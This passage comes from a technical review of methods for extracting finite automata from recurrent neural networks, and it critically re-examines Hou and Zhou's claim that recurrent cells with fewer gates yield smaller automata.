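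| From | To A | To B | To D | Arrow LISOR keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 8 | 0 | B |
| A | 0 | 12 | 0 | B |
| B | 0 | 8 | 3 | B |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | D |

Eight of the 11 moves from B stay in B, because one zero has become two. The other three go to D, because two zeros have become three. LISOR keeps the arrow from B to B and drops the arrow from B to D, which was the only way into D. The resulting automaton accepts every non-empty string.

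The three lost moves are less than 5 per cent of the 64 that we recorded. The damage grows with the length of the string, because a longer string is more likely to contain three zeros in a row:

| Length | Strings without three zeros in a row | Accuracy of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| 10 | 504 of 1,024 | 49% |
| 20 | 223,317 of 1,048,576 | 21% |

Dropping rare moves can also be harmless, or even useful. Suppose that $k = 4$, with a separate cluster C for two trailing zeros, and that the clustering is right except that the vector for the string 100 is assigned to B. Row B for the symbol 0 now contains six moves to C, two to B and one to D. LISOR drops three of the nine moves, a larger share than before, but the automaton recognises the language correctly because the majority rule removes the noise from the stray vector. The damage depends much more on whether a cluster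 systematically mixes strings with different futures than on the share of moves dropped.

According to Hou and Zhou, the dropped moves are why the accuracy of their automata could fluctuate as $k$ increased, and why the 13-cluster automaton they drew for an LSTM had four states cut off from the rest. Sparse data probably contributed. On the 0110 task the network makes only 48 moves between clusters, and 13 clusters with two symbols need 26 arrows, so there are fewer than two observations per arrow on average. A cluster that holds only vectors from the ends of strings has no outgoing moves, and the maximum of a row of zeros does not determine a next state.

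Keeping the proportions avoids discarding anything. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* (Jacobsson, Frank and Federici) describes an algorithm called CrySSMEx that starts with a single state and treats an ambiguous arrow as a sign that the state is too coarse. In the example above, B leads to B with probability 8/11 and to D with probability 3/11. CrySSMEx would split B according to where its vectors go next, which separates one trailing zero from two. It then merges states that the data do not distinguish and repeats until every arrow is certain. The drawback is that one may have to accept a machine with probabilities or wait for a much larger one. On an ungated network trained to predict the next word of a sentence, the machine had seven states after two rounds, and several of its arrows were still uncertain.

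### Learning from queries and counterexamples

One can also build the automaton from the network's answers to queries. Dana Angluin's $L^*$ algorithm, published in 1987, learns a minimal automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the reply must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

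$L^*$ keeps its results in a table. The rows are strings read so far, the columns are possible continuations, and each entry is the verdict on the two joined together. For the three-zeros language the table ends up containing these rows:

| String so far | Then nothing | Then 0 | Then 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
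| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

Each distinct row becomes a state. To find the state that follows row 0 after reading a 1, $L^*$ looks up the row for 01. That row contains three accepts, like the row for the empty string, so the transition leads back to the start state. The four distinct rows correspond to the four classes of strings that the Myhill–Nerode theorem requires, and $L^*$ finds them without clustering.

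Running the string through the network answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder. *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud) notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent network and an automaton are equivalent. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav) approximates the equivalence query by dividing the network's hidden state space into regions, which form a rough second automaton, and comparing this with the automaton that $L^*$ proposes. When the two disagree on a string, the method checks how the network classifies it. If the $L^*$ automaton was wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the regions were wrong, the method splits one of them and starts the comparison again.

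The partition can therefore start with a single region. The first split cuts it along the 10 dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, producing up to 1,024 regions. Each later split adds one region by using a support vector machine (a standard classifier) to fit a curved boundary around one vector. Every state in the automaton is based on the network's actual outputs, so a bad partition can waste time or make the search stop too early, but it cannot add a superfluous state, a guarantee that LISOR lacks.

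This method recovered each of the seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds from two-layer GRUs with 100 units per layer. Within a 30-second limit, it recovered the exact target language from 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages with 5 or 10 states. In one of the other runs, it produced a two-state automaton for a five-state language.

Searching through the hidden states worked better than random sampling on two networks, a GRU and an LSTM, trained to recognise balanced parentheses. This language is not regular, so a finite automaton can only get it right up to some depth of nesting. After 400 seconds, the search had reached depth 8 on both networks, whereas random strings had led to depth 2 on the GRU and 3 on the LSTM. A k-means extraction with up to 100 clusters only came close to depth 3.

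The method works poorly when the network's behaviour is complicated. It extracted an automaton with 134 states from an LSTM trained on simple email addresses, but the automaton's agreement with the network on the training set was close to chance. The counterexamples were more informative than the automaton, since they included strings such as "25.net" that the network wrongly accepted.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues replace the support vector machine with something cheaper. When two vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ must go to different regions, they cut the region with the flat boundary halfway between them:

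$$(h_2 - h_1)\cdot\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 + h_2)\right) = 0.$$

This takes a subtraction and an average, with no classifier to fit. On an LSTM trained on the third Tomita grammar, extraction took 3.4 seconds instead of 8.1, although on most languages both versions reached the 10-second limit. The automata agreed completely with the network for 25 of 27 LSTMs and 23 of 27 GRUs, each with a single layer of 16 units. The hardest language was the set of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. An automaton for it has to track the last five symbols, which takes 32 states. The one extracted from the LSTM had 28 states and a fidelity of 68 per cent.

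Their results also include an LSTM that learned the wrong language. It was only 83 per cent accurate on the fifth Tomita grammar, which requires even numbers of both symbols, but the automaton extracted from it matched its output on every test string. The extracted automaton had four states, the same number as the correct automaton.

Equivalence queries can do without hidden states altogether. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, work with languages that have nested brackets and therefore learn tree automata, but their replacement for the equivalence query is simply random sampling with a guarantee. At the $i$-th equivalence query they draw

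$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

random examples and accept the automaton if it agrees with the network on all of them. The probability of ever accepting an automaton that is wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of examples is then at most $\delta$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first query takes 369 examples and the tenth takes 993. The guarantee covers only the distribution from which the examples come, so an automaton can pass and still miss a rare kind of string, which is what happened to random sampling on the balanced parentheses. In return, the method works on any model that accepts or rejects, including transformers, which have no recurrent state.

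### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis start from the opposite end to $L^*$, with far too many states. They run a few hundred short strings through the network and build a prefix tree, which has one state for every beginning of every string. Each state carries the network's verdict on that beginning and the hidden vector at that point. The tree reproduces the network's answers on these strings but cannot accept any string outside them. The method then merges two states if their verdicts agree and their vectors point in nearly the same direction:

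$$\cos(h, h') > 1 - \kappa.$$

Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings of any length. The method then minimises the automaton. It requires choosing a threshold $\kappa$ instead of the number of states. At $\kappa = 0.5$ the method merged so much on the second Tomita grammar that the automaton accepted only the empty string. At 0.01 the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation removed. With 300 strings of length 10, the method found the right automaton for the first six Tomita grammars in all five runs and for the seventh in three of five.

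These networks were all ungated, and I would worry about using cosine similarity on gated ones. It ignores the length of a vector, so (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.9) count as identical. That is safe when every hidden value is close to −1 or 1, because two vectors of 100 values that differ in a single unit then have a cosine of 0.98, and a threshold of 0.99 keeps them apart. But a GRU can hold intermediate values, and an LSTM's cell state can count upwards along one direction without changing the cosine. Merrill and Tsilivis consider their method suitable for GRUs but warn that for an LSTM it may give only a finite approximation of more complex behaviour.

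All the methods so far assume a finite alphabet, but many networks read real numbers, such as sensor measurements. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* extends state merging to such networks by labelling arrows with intervals instead of symbols. The user first divides the possible inputs into classes, for instance [−10, 0) and [0, 10]. The algorithm builds a prefix tree from recorded runs, in which inputs of the same class follow the same arrow from a state. For each state, it keeps a box around all the hidden vectors that reach it. It merges states with the same verdict if the midpoints of their boxes point in similar directions.

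The inputs have to be divided into classes that suit the network. If the network accepts one sequence and rejects another that goes through the same classes in the same order, the classes are too coarse and the user has to try finer ones. The paper's tests used versions of the Tomita grammars in which positive and negative numbers replace the two symbols. For all seven, the automata had a fidelity of 100 per cent and as many states as those for the original grammars. However, the input classes were chosen to match the languages, which would be harder with a network trained on real measurements, and these tests too covered only ungated networks.

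### Training the network to have discrete states

Much of the difficulty disappears if the network has discrete states to begin with. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, add a component to the cell that pulls every hidden state towards one of $k$ learned vectors, the centroids $s_1, \dots, s_k$. If $u_t$ is the output of the ordinary cell, the new hidden state is a weighted average of the centroids:

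$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t \cdot s_j/\tau)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharp the choice is. With two centroids whose products with $u_t$ are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at $\tau = 1$, but at $\tau = 0.1$ the first weight exceeds 0.9999. As $\tau$ approaches 0, a state-regularised GRU provably becomes equivalent to a deterministic finite automaton. Extraction counts transitions and keeps the most frequent, as in LISOR, but there are few or no rarer ones to drop. GRUs trained on five of the Tomita grammars had 50 centroids available but used only as many as the minimal automaton needs. The experiment omitted the other two grammars because the ordinary GRU had not reached full training accuracy on them within an hour.

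This construction makes gates easier to study. A GRU computes its gates from $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, so if $h_{t-1}$ is always one of $k$ centroids, each pair of state and symbol has exactly one vector of gate values, which one could write on the corresponding arrow. In an ordinary GRU, the gate values on an arrow vary from string to string.

The proof does not extend to LSTMs, because the cell state bypasses the centroids and can take any value. When the authors trained a state-regularised LSTM on balanced parentheses, its hidden state used little more than two centroids, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and the count of open parentheses moved into the cell state. An automaton read off the centroids would miss the count entirely. (This LSTM also had extra connections that let its gates read the cell state.)

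The constraint can also reduce accuracy. On handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time, the state-regularised GRU had an error rate of 13.6 per cent, while a state-regularised LSTM, whose cell state is unconstrained, had an error rate of 1.4 per cent. The method also only explains networks trained with centroids. An existing GRU would have to be retrained, and it may then use its gates differently.

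### Which methods look inside the network

| Method | What it uses from the network | What a state stands for before any minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| LISOR (Hou and Zhou) | hidden vectors, and the classifier's verdicts on cluster centres | a cluster of hidden vectors |
| $L^*$ with regions (Wickramasinghe and colleagues, and Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav before them) | answers to build the automaton, hidden vectors to look for counterexamples | strings with the same answers for every continuation tested |
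| $L^*$ with random sampling (da Silva and Yovine) | answers only | inputs with the same answers in every context tested |
| State merging (Merrill and Tsilivis) | answers and hidden vectors | string beginnings with the same answer and similar vectors |
| State regularisation (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert) | centroids and the moves between them | a learned centroid |

An automaton built from answers alone carries no information about gates. If a GRU, an LSTM and a transformer all recognise the three-zeros language perfectly, a successful run of $L^*$ returns the same four states for each, although the transformer has no recurrent gates. This is also true when $L^*$ uses hidden vectors to find counterexamples. Those vectors affect which strings it tries and when it stops, but the states still come from the table of answers. If two such automata differ in size, the networks accept different languages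 or the search stopped too early.

Minimisation has the same effect on the other methods, since the minimal automaton depends only on the language. Anything the extraction reveals about the network's interior is in the clusters before minimisation and the record of which vectors belong to which state. Merrill and Tsilivis found that the number of states before minimisation tended to fall as they kept training networks that already had perfect accuracy. So that number reflects something about the network besides its language, but it also depends on how long the network was trained.

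Even the methods that use hidden vectors do not record gate values, so matching gates to the automaton's arrows takes a separate run of the network. Muškardin and colleagues label each hidden vector with the state that the correct minimal automaton is in at that moment. The same labeling would work for gate values, with an automaton extracted by any of these methods, including $L^*$.

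## What the size of the automaton was taken to say about gates

Hou and Zhou compared the sizes of the automata that LISOR extracted from the four kinds of cell, without looking at gate values. Because MGUs gave the smallest automata, Hou and Zhou concluded that a recurrent network needs a gate but should have as few gates as possible, though their trial-by-trial results support a much narrower claim.

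### Two tasks with binary strings

There are only 16 binary strings of length four, so the 1,000 training strings for the 0110 task were mostly duplicates. The test set had 100 random strings. For the three-zeros task, "000", Hou and Zhou generated 3,000 strings of random length for training and 500 for testing. They ran five trials for each kind of cell on each task, each with different initial weights.

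They preferred small values of $k$, the number of clusters, because a small automaton is easier to follow and less likely to overfit. The target accuracy was lower on 000 (70 per cent instead of 100) because neither the networks nor the automata mastered that task. These are the average values of $k$ at which the automata first reached the target:

| Task and clustering | SRN (no gate) | MGU (one) | GRU (two) | LSTM (three) |
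|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110, k-means++ | 11 | 6 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| 0110, with position features | 10.6 | 6 | 19.6 | 25.2 |
| 000, k-means++ | 72.2 | 13.6 | 159.4 | 31.8 |
| 000, with position features | 56.2 | 12.2 | 157.2 | 34.4 |

The MGU has the lowest average in every row. It also leads in plots of the automata's average accuracy against $k$.

### Film reviews with two clusters

For the film reviews, Hou and Zhou trained networks of the same size on 2,000 reviews from the IMDB website, with each word encoded as a vector of 300 numbers. They tried values of $k$ from 2 to 20, found that smaller values worked better, and reported results for $k = 2$. With the number of clusters fixed, they compared the cells by accuracy. All figures are averages over five networks, in per cent:

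| Cell | Network accuracy | Automaton accuracy (k-means++) | Fidelity (k-means++) | Automaton accuracy (position features) | Fidelity (position features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | 64.7 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 59.2 | 71.9 |
| MGU | 81.8 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 77.8 |
| GRU | 81.1 | 66.2 | 72.1 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| LSTM | 72.0 | 66.9 | 75.1 | 66.9 | 75.3 |

The MGU automata were the most accurate under both kinds of clustering. A majority vote among the five MGU automata was more accurate still, at 74.0 per cent under k-means++ and 85.0 per cent with position features. Under k-means++, however, the LSTM automata had the most accurate vote, at 75.0 per cent.

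In an automaton with two states, each word of a review either leaves the state unchanged, sends the automaton to one particular state, or swaps the two. The verdict therefore depends on the last word that forces a particular state and on any swaps after it. If "wonderful" leads to the accepting state from both states, the automaton classifies a review ending in "not wonderful" as positive.

To see what the states meant, Hou and Zhou listed words that take the MGU automata from state 0 to state 1. In two trials, state 1 was the accepting state, and the list has more than a hundred positive words, such as "spectacular" and "flawless", and 17 negative ones, such as "painful". In two other trials, state 1 was the rejecting state, and the list has only six positive words and a great many negative ones, including "dullest" and "boring". Sorting the words involves some judgement, since "exceptionally"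 is listed as negative in one version of the paper and positive in a later one.

The lists are good evidence that the MGU's hidden state tracks sentiment, but not evidence about gates, because there are no matching lists for the SRN, which might look much the same. The lists also vary a lot from network to network. Only 19 of the roughly 130 words in the first list occur in both automata. Hou and Zhou see this as a reason to combine several automata, since each covers only part of the vocabulary. The variation could also mean that many of the words were listed because of the networks' initial weights.

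### The gate as a regulariser

Hou and Zhou "tend to treat the gate as a regularizer", something that keeps a model from becoming more complex than it needs to be. In their view, the gate controls the complexity of both the automaton and the space of hidden states. They argue that a network without any gate underfits. They summarise the finding as "gate is important for RNN but the less the better", and recommend that designers of new cells include a gate but use as few as possible.

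Zhou had helped design the MGU two years earlier. Zhou and colleagues expected at the time that a cell with one gate would be easier to analyse, but they wrote that they were not proposing a "better" network, and that it would be hard to say which network was better without a carefully designed common set of benchmarks.

The regulariser idea has to mean that one gate restrains complexity and further gates increase it, because if every gate restrained complexity, an LSTM should give the simplest automata. On this reading, automata should shrink from no gate to one and grow from one gate to three, which is what the averages for 0110 show. On 000, however, the three-gate LSTM needed a fifth as many clusters as the two-gate GRU under k-means++, so fewer gates were not better. The SRN, which has no gates, needed fewer than half as many clusters as the GRU, so gates were not needed to keep the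 automaton small.

The film reviews fit the idea better because the SRN was clearly the worst network there. But the GRU and the MGU were almost equally accurate on them.

### The individual trials

Averages over five trials can hide a lot. These are the k-means++ results in ascending order, with the averages recalculated:

| Task | Cell | Clusters needed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | SRN | 5, 6, 9, 13, 22 | 11 | 9 |
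| 0110 | MGU | 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 0110 | GRU | 7, 8, 8, 9, 25 | 11.4 | 8 |
| 0110 | LSTM | 9, 12, 13, 17, 22 | 14.6 | 13 |
| 000 | SRN | 28, 28, 41, 84, 180 | 72.2 | 41 |
| 000 | MGU | 6, 7, 8, 9, 38 | 13.6 | 8 |
| 000 | GRU | 85, 109, and over 200 three times | at least 159.4 | over 200 |
| 000 | LSTM | 19, 20, 22, 26, 72 | 31.8 | 22 |

The GRU's average on 0110 is 11.4, not the printed 11.2, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. A single trial with 25 clusters pulls the average up, and the median is 8, only two more than the MGU's. By the median, the GRU has fewer clusters than the SRN on 0110, though by the average it has slightly more.

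The GRU's average on 000 relies on placeholder values. In three of the five trials, the automaton never reached 70 per cent with up to 200 clusters, so Hou and Zhou entered 201 for each. If those networks had needed 500 clusters, the average would be about 339. We can conclude only that the typical GRU failed the test.

With position features, two trials on 0110 also failed, one with a GRU and one with an LSTM, and Hou and Zhou entered 65 for each. Without these two entries, the averages fall from 19.6 to 8.25 for the GRU and from 25.2 to 15.25 for the LSTM. The medians, with the failed trials included, are 8 and 15. The apparently large gap between these cells and the MGU therefore comes mostly from one failed trial for each cell.

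Those failures probably come more from the clustering than from the gates. Strings that begin with the same symbols pass through the same hidden states until they differ, so the 64 vectors recorded for 0110 include at most 30 different ones (two after the first symbol, then four, eight and sixteen). With 30 clusters, k-means++ can give each different vector its own cluster, and the automaton then reproduces the network's answers on all 16 strings. A network that has learned the task must therefore succeed by $k = 30$. Position features remove this guarantee because they make all 64 vectors different. At $k = 64$ the start state has eight equally frequent moves for the symbol 0, one for each string that begins with 0, and each leads to a different cluster. LISOR keeps only one of these moves, so the automaton can follow only one of the eight strings.

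The minimal automaton for the language that contains only 0110 has six states. Five of them stand for the beginnings of 0110, from the empty string to the complete one, and the sixth stands for all other strings. LISOR supplies the start state itself, so five clusters are enough. Two of the MGUs and one SRN reached this number. The cluster counts compared on 0110 range from about 5 to 30.

Hou and Zhou write that the MGU needed the fewest clusters in every trial on 0110. That is true only if ties count, because the SRN needed the same number in the third trial (6) and the fourth (5). On 000, the LSTM needed fewer clusters than the MGU in the first trial (26 versus 38). Sharing a trial number does not make an SRN and an MGU a natural pair, so it is better to compare all five results for one cell with all five for another.

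Ten numbers can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and one group lies entirely below the other in only 2 of them. If the kind of cell made no difference, a separation that complete would occur by chance 0.8 per cent of the time. An exact rank test extends this reasoning to groups that overlap. For the MGU and the SRN on 0110, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 22 per cent of the time, so those ten trials do not show that one gate is better than none. For the same two cells on 000, the probability is 3 per cent, which is reasonable evidence of a difference. For the MGU and the LSTM on 000, it is about 10 per cent.

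On 000, every LSTM needed fewer clusters than every GRU, with the worst LSTM needing 72 and the best GRU 85. Five trials per cell could not give stronger evidence that three gates produced smaller automata than two on this task. The figure for the SRN's advantage over the GRU on 000 is 3 per cent, the same as for the MGU's advantage over the SRN. The trials therefore support the claim that having no gates is better than having two as strongly as they support the claim that having one is better than having none.

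The drawings of the automata make all four cells look better on 000 than their average results. Hou and Zhou say they drew the trials closest to the average, but for 000 they drew the trial with the fewest clusters for each cell, which was 6 for the MGU, 28 for the SRN, 85 for the GRU and 19 for the LSTM.

### What trivial automata score

A target accuracy means little unless we know what a trivial automaton would score. On 0110, an automaton that rejects every string is right on 15 of the 16, or 93.75 per cent. High accuracy with very few clusters is therefore no achievement on this task, and only the target of 100 per cent is informative.

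For 000, one has to count the strings of length $n$ that contain no run of three zeros. If $n$ is at least 3, such a string ends in 1, 10 or 100, and whatever comes before that ending is a shorter string of the same kind. Hence

$$a(n) = a(n-1) + a(n-2) + a(n-3), \qquad a(0) = 1,\ a(1) = 2,\ a(2) = 4.$$

If each symbol is a fair coin toss, the share of strings with no run of three zeros falls from 75 per cent at length 5 to 21 per cent at length 20. If every length from 5 to 20 is equally likely, the overall share is 43 per cent, so an automaton that always answers "contains a run of three zeros" is correct on the other 57 per cent.

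Slightly less trivial rules get close to the target of 70 per cent or pass it:

| The automaton answers "contains three zeros" if the string ... | States needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| is any string at all | 1 | 57.0% |
| has at least ten symbols | 11 | 65.6% |
| contains two zeros in a row | 3 | 69.9% |
| contains four zeros in a row | 5 | 73.1% |
| contains three zeros in a row | 4 | 100% |

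An automaton can therefore reach the target with the wrong rule. One that looks for four zeros reaches it, and one that looks for two falls just short and would pass about half the time on a random test set of 500 strings. Each value of $k$ also gives another chance to pass, because the count ends at the first success.

These figures depend on how Hou and Zhou drew the strings. If every string of length 5 to 20 were equally likely, half of them would have 20 symbols, and always answering "contains three zeros" would score 77 per cent. But they write that they chose the lengths at random, which suggests that long strings were not so dominant. If a constant answer could score 77 per cent, it would also be odd that no automaton with fewer than six clusters reached 70 per cent.

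Four clusters would suffice for a perfect score if each corresponded to one state of the minimal automaton. The best of the 20 networks needed six clusters to reach 70 per cent, and three of the GRUs did not reach it with 200. When results fall this far short, the number of clusters depends at least as much on how badly the network learned the language, and on how much LISOR lost by recording one layer of three and dropping the rarer transitions, as on the complexity of the rule the network learned. The number is therefore not a measure of that complexity.

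### Other differences between the networks

The networks differed in accuracy as well as in number of gates, and the differences in accuracy carry over to automata that are faithful to the networks. On the film reviews, the MGUs were on average 17 percentage points more accurate than the SRNs.

Most of this effect disappears when the automata are scored by fidelity. With k-means++, the MGU automata were almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the SRN automata, but their fidelity was only 2 points higher. The LSTM automata had the highest fidelity, 75.1 per cent against the MGU's 74.9. The standard error for a single automaton scored on 200 reviews is about 3 points, so the test is too imprecise to rank the four cells. With position features, the MGU had the highest fidelity, but its 2.5-point lead over the LSTM is still smaller than the standard error.

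The link between fidelity and accuracy also shows how many of the automata's mistakes came from the networks. The SRNs were wrong on 35.3 per cent of reviews, their k-means++ automata were wrong on 39.6 per cent, and the two disagreed on 27.1 per cent. If all three figures come from the same reviews, both were wrong on

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(35.3 + 39.6 - 27.1) = 23.9 \text{ per cent}.$$

About 60 per cent of the SRN automata's mistakes were also the network's mistakes, compared with 38 per cent for the MGU. The network's own mistakes could also explain the GRU's failures on 000, because an automaton extracted from a GRU that had barely learned the language would be unlikely to reach 70 per cent at any size.

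The networks also differ in size, because each extra gate adds a weight matrix. If a single number encodes each binary symbol, a network with three layers of 10 units has 540 weights and biases as an SRN, 1,080 as an MGU, 1,620 as a GRU and 2,160 as an LSTM. On the film reviews, where each word is a vector of 300 numbers, the totals range from 3,530 for the SRN to 14,120 for the LSTM, and there were only 2,000 reviews to train on. Any benefit of fewer gates could therefore just come from having fewer weights to overfit with, although this would not explain why the SRN did worse than the MGU.

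One could instead compare networks with similar numbers of weights. An SRN with 14 units per layer, a GRU with 8 or an LSTM with 7 has roughly as many weights as an MGU with 10. But the hidden vectors would then have different lengths, which changes the clustering problem. Both comparisons are worth making, because a result that held under both would be better evidence of the effect of gates.

Zhou and colleagues compared the MGU and the GRU at similar sizes on predicting the next word in the Penn TreeBank, a collection of English text. They scored the networks by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are, where lower is better. A GRU with 722,400 weights had a perplexity of 102.33, and an MGU with 702,000 had 105.89, so the second gate helped slightly. This result concerns prediction and does not contradict a claim about the size of automata, but it is evidence against "the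 less the better" as general advice for designing networks.

The LSTM was at a further disadvantage because LISOR left out its cell state, and so may have needed more clusters. The LSTM's large automata on 0110 are therefore weak evidence that a third gate adds complexity. Its advantage over the GRU on 000 is more striking because it came despite this omission.

The film-review experiment used the same 200 reviews for extraction and scoring, which affects the results for all four cells. LISOR does not use the correct labels, so the automata could not simply memorise the answers. But many words are rare, and if a word occurs only once while the network is in a given cluster, its arrow copies what the network did that time. Scoring the automaton on the same review then partly repeats the network's own run. Fidelity would probably be lower on new reviews. Choosing $k = 2$ because it worked best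 on these reviews would also inflate the scores.

### What the trials do support

The MGU result on 000 is hard to dismiss as luck. Four of the five MGUs reached the target with 6 to 9 clusters, while none of the other 15 networks did so with fewer than 19. With position features, four MGUs again reached it with 6 to 9, and the best of the others took 18. Under this training procedure, the top layer of an MGU was easier to summarise with a few clusters than that of the other cells, which is useful to anyone who wants to extract a small automaton from a network of this size.

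The MGU's smaller automata could be due to its single gate, its smaller number of weights, or better training on this task. The closest to a controlled comparison is the MGU against the GRU, because Zhou and colleagues made the MGU by setting the GRU's reset gate equal to its update gate. A GRU whose two gates have the same weights is equivalent to an MGU, so any small automaton that LISOR extracted from an MGU could also have come from a GRU. The second gate therefore does not force the automaton to be larger. The two networks differed in the solutions that training found, which depend on the initial weights, the learning rate and the amount of data as well as on the number of gates.

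## Whether the result holds for more networks and languages

Hou and Zhou trained only 20 networks on each binary task. Later studies trained thousands on dozens of languages and ranked the cells differently. The GRU, which did worst on the three-zeros language, did best in a clustering test on 1,350 networks. None of these studies included the MGU, so none directly tests Hou and Zhou's main result.

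### The clustering hypothesis

Counting clusters reveals something about a network only if the clusters correspond to automaton states. John Kolen argued in 1993 that they might not. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain his point in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a network can push two nearly identical hidden vectors further apart at every step. If the distance doubles with each symbol, two vectors that start 0.001 apart are more than 1 apart after ten symbols. Vectors from one cluster can then reach different clusters after the same symbols, so the extracted automaton appears nondeterministic even though the network is deterministic.

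Wang and colleagues trained networks from random initial hidden vectors and found that the choice of vector had little effect on the automata once $k$ was large enough. This answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't measure how far neighbouring vectors drift apart later in a string. They also found that some extracted automata classified long strings more accurately than their networks did, even though some of these automata were not fully correct. This is direct evidence against Hou and Zhou's argument that an extracted automaton cannot be more accurate than its network.

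### A test against known automata

In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures* (2024), Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,950 networks. They knew an automaton for each language, so they could label every hidden vector with the automaton's state and check whether vectors in the same cluster had the same label.

Their 59 regular languages included three Tomita grammars (the third, fifth and seventh), a model of a messaging server, and 54 randomly generated automata with 5 to 12 states. Some of the automata produce one of several outputs in each state instead of accepting or rejecting. For each language they trained LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of Elman network (another name for the SRN), one with tanh and one with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. With two networks of each kind at each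 of three sizes, they had 59 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,416 networks, and they kept the 1,350 that were at least 80 per cent accurate. The other 600 networks learned 15 context-free languages, such as balanced brackets.

The training was much more thorough than Hou and Zhou's. Each network trained on 50,000 strings of up to 15 symbols, and the goal was a perfect score on 2,000 validation strings in three consecutive passes through the training data. For LSTMs, the hidden and cell states were clustered together.

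### Weighted ambiguity

To measure how mixed a cluster is, Muškardin and colleagues use entropy. If $p_q$ is the share of vectors in cluster $k$ that have the label $q$, and the automaton has $|Q|$ states, then

$$\mathrm{amb}(k) = -\sum_{q} p_q \log_{|Q|} p_q.$$

The result is 0 if all the vectors have the same label and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the states. The weighted ambiguity of a whole clustering averages this over the clusters, in proportion to their sizes:

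$$\mathrm{wamb} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\mathrm{amb}(k),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of vectors in cluster $k$ and $N$ is the total.

The earlier example with three clusters for the three-zeros language had 64 vectors. Cluster B mixed 20 vectors that follow exactly one zero with 8 that follow exactly two. The automaton has four states, so

$$\mathrm{amb}(B) = -\tfrac{20}{28}\log_4\tfrac{20}{28} - \tfrac{8}{28}\log_4\tfrac{8}{28} \approx 0.43.$$

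The other two clusters are pure, so the weighted ambiguity is $\tfrac{28}{64} \times 0.43 \approx 0.19$. LISOR turned this clustering into an automaton that accepts every non-empty string, even though the ambiguity may look low.

In the version of the example with four clusters, one cluster held 20 vectors of one state and 2 of another, because two of the 16 strings begin with the misplaced 100. This gives a weighted ambiguity of about 0.08, yet LISOR produced a correct automaton. Extraction can therefore succeed without a weighted ambiguity of 0, which Muškardin and colleagues call a perfect clustering. A value of 0 does guarantee a correct automaton if the network is accurate and the sample contains every transition.

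### Results for regular languages

Logistic regression, which fits flat boundaries between labelled groups, separated the automaton states perfectly in 91 per cent of the 1,350 networks. It had access to the labels, so this shows that suitable boundaries exist but not that a clustering method will find them. K-means had to work without labels. In this table, $n$ is the number of states in the known automaton:

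| Method | Average number of groups | Perfect | Share of networks | Mean weighted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 1,235 | 91% | 0.004 |
| K-means, $k = n$ | 8.5 | 49 | 4% | 0.395 |
| K-means, $k = 2n$ | 16 | 209 | 15% | 0.200 |
| K-means, $k = 4n$ | 33 | 432 | 32% | 0.068 |
| K-means, $k = 6n$ | 50 | 629 | 47% | 0.032 |
| K-means, $k = 8n$ | 67 | 783 | 58% | 0.018 |
| Mean shift, narrowest setting | 391 | 1,331 | 99% | 0.005 |

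With one cluster per state, k-means almost always failed. Its 49 successes are doubtful, because it also had 42 perfect results with $n-1$ clusters. A perfect result with $n-1$ clusters is impossible if the sample contains all $n$ states, since some cluster would have to hold two of them. The sample presumably missed a state in those 42 cases, and many of the 49 successes may come from the same networks.

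The improvement at larger $k$ fits the idea that a network uses several clusters for one state. When Muškardin and colleagues applied Hou and Zhou's extraction to perfect clusterings, the automata were larger than necessary, but minimisation reduced them to the correct ones. More clusters also make a low score easier to get. Mean shift, a method that looks for dense regions, came close to 100 per cent by dividing about 2,500 vectors into 391 clusters on average, which left many clusters with very few vectors.

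Some networks also had much worse results than the averages. With $k = 8n$, the worst had a weighted ambiguity of 0.67. A statistical test of whether 95 per cent of networks had a weighted ambiguity below 0.05 was significant only for mean shift at its narrowest setting.

Networks that had learned their language more accurately tended to have lower weighted ambiguity, with a correlation of −0.80. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because the labels come from the correct automaton, and a network that has learned different rules need not form clusters that match those labels.

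The initial weights matter too. In the 2023 version of the study, Muškardin and colleagues also added random noise to their hand-set Elman networks and then trained them. For 90 of the 95 networks that reached full accuracy, k-means with $8n$ clusters was perfect. So ungated networks can form very clean clusters if training starts from good initial weights.

### Context-free languages

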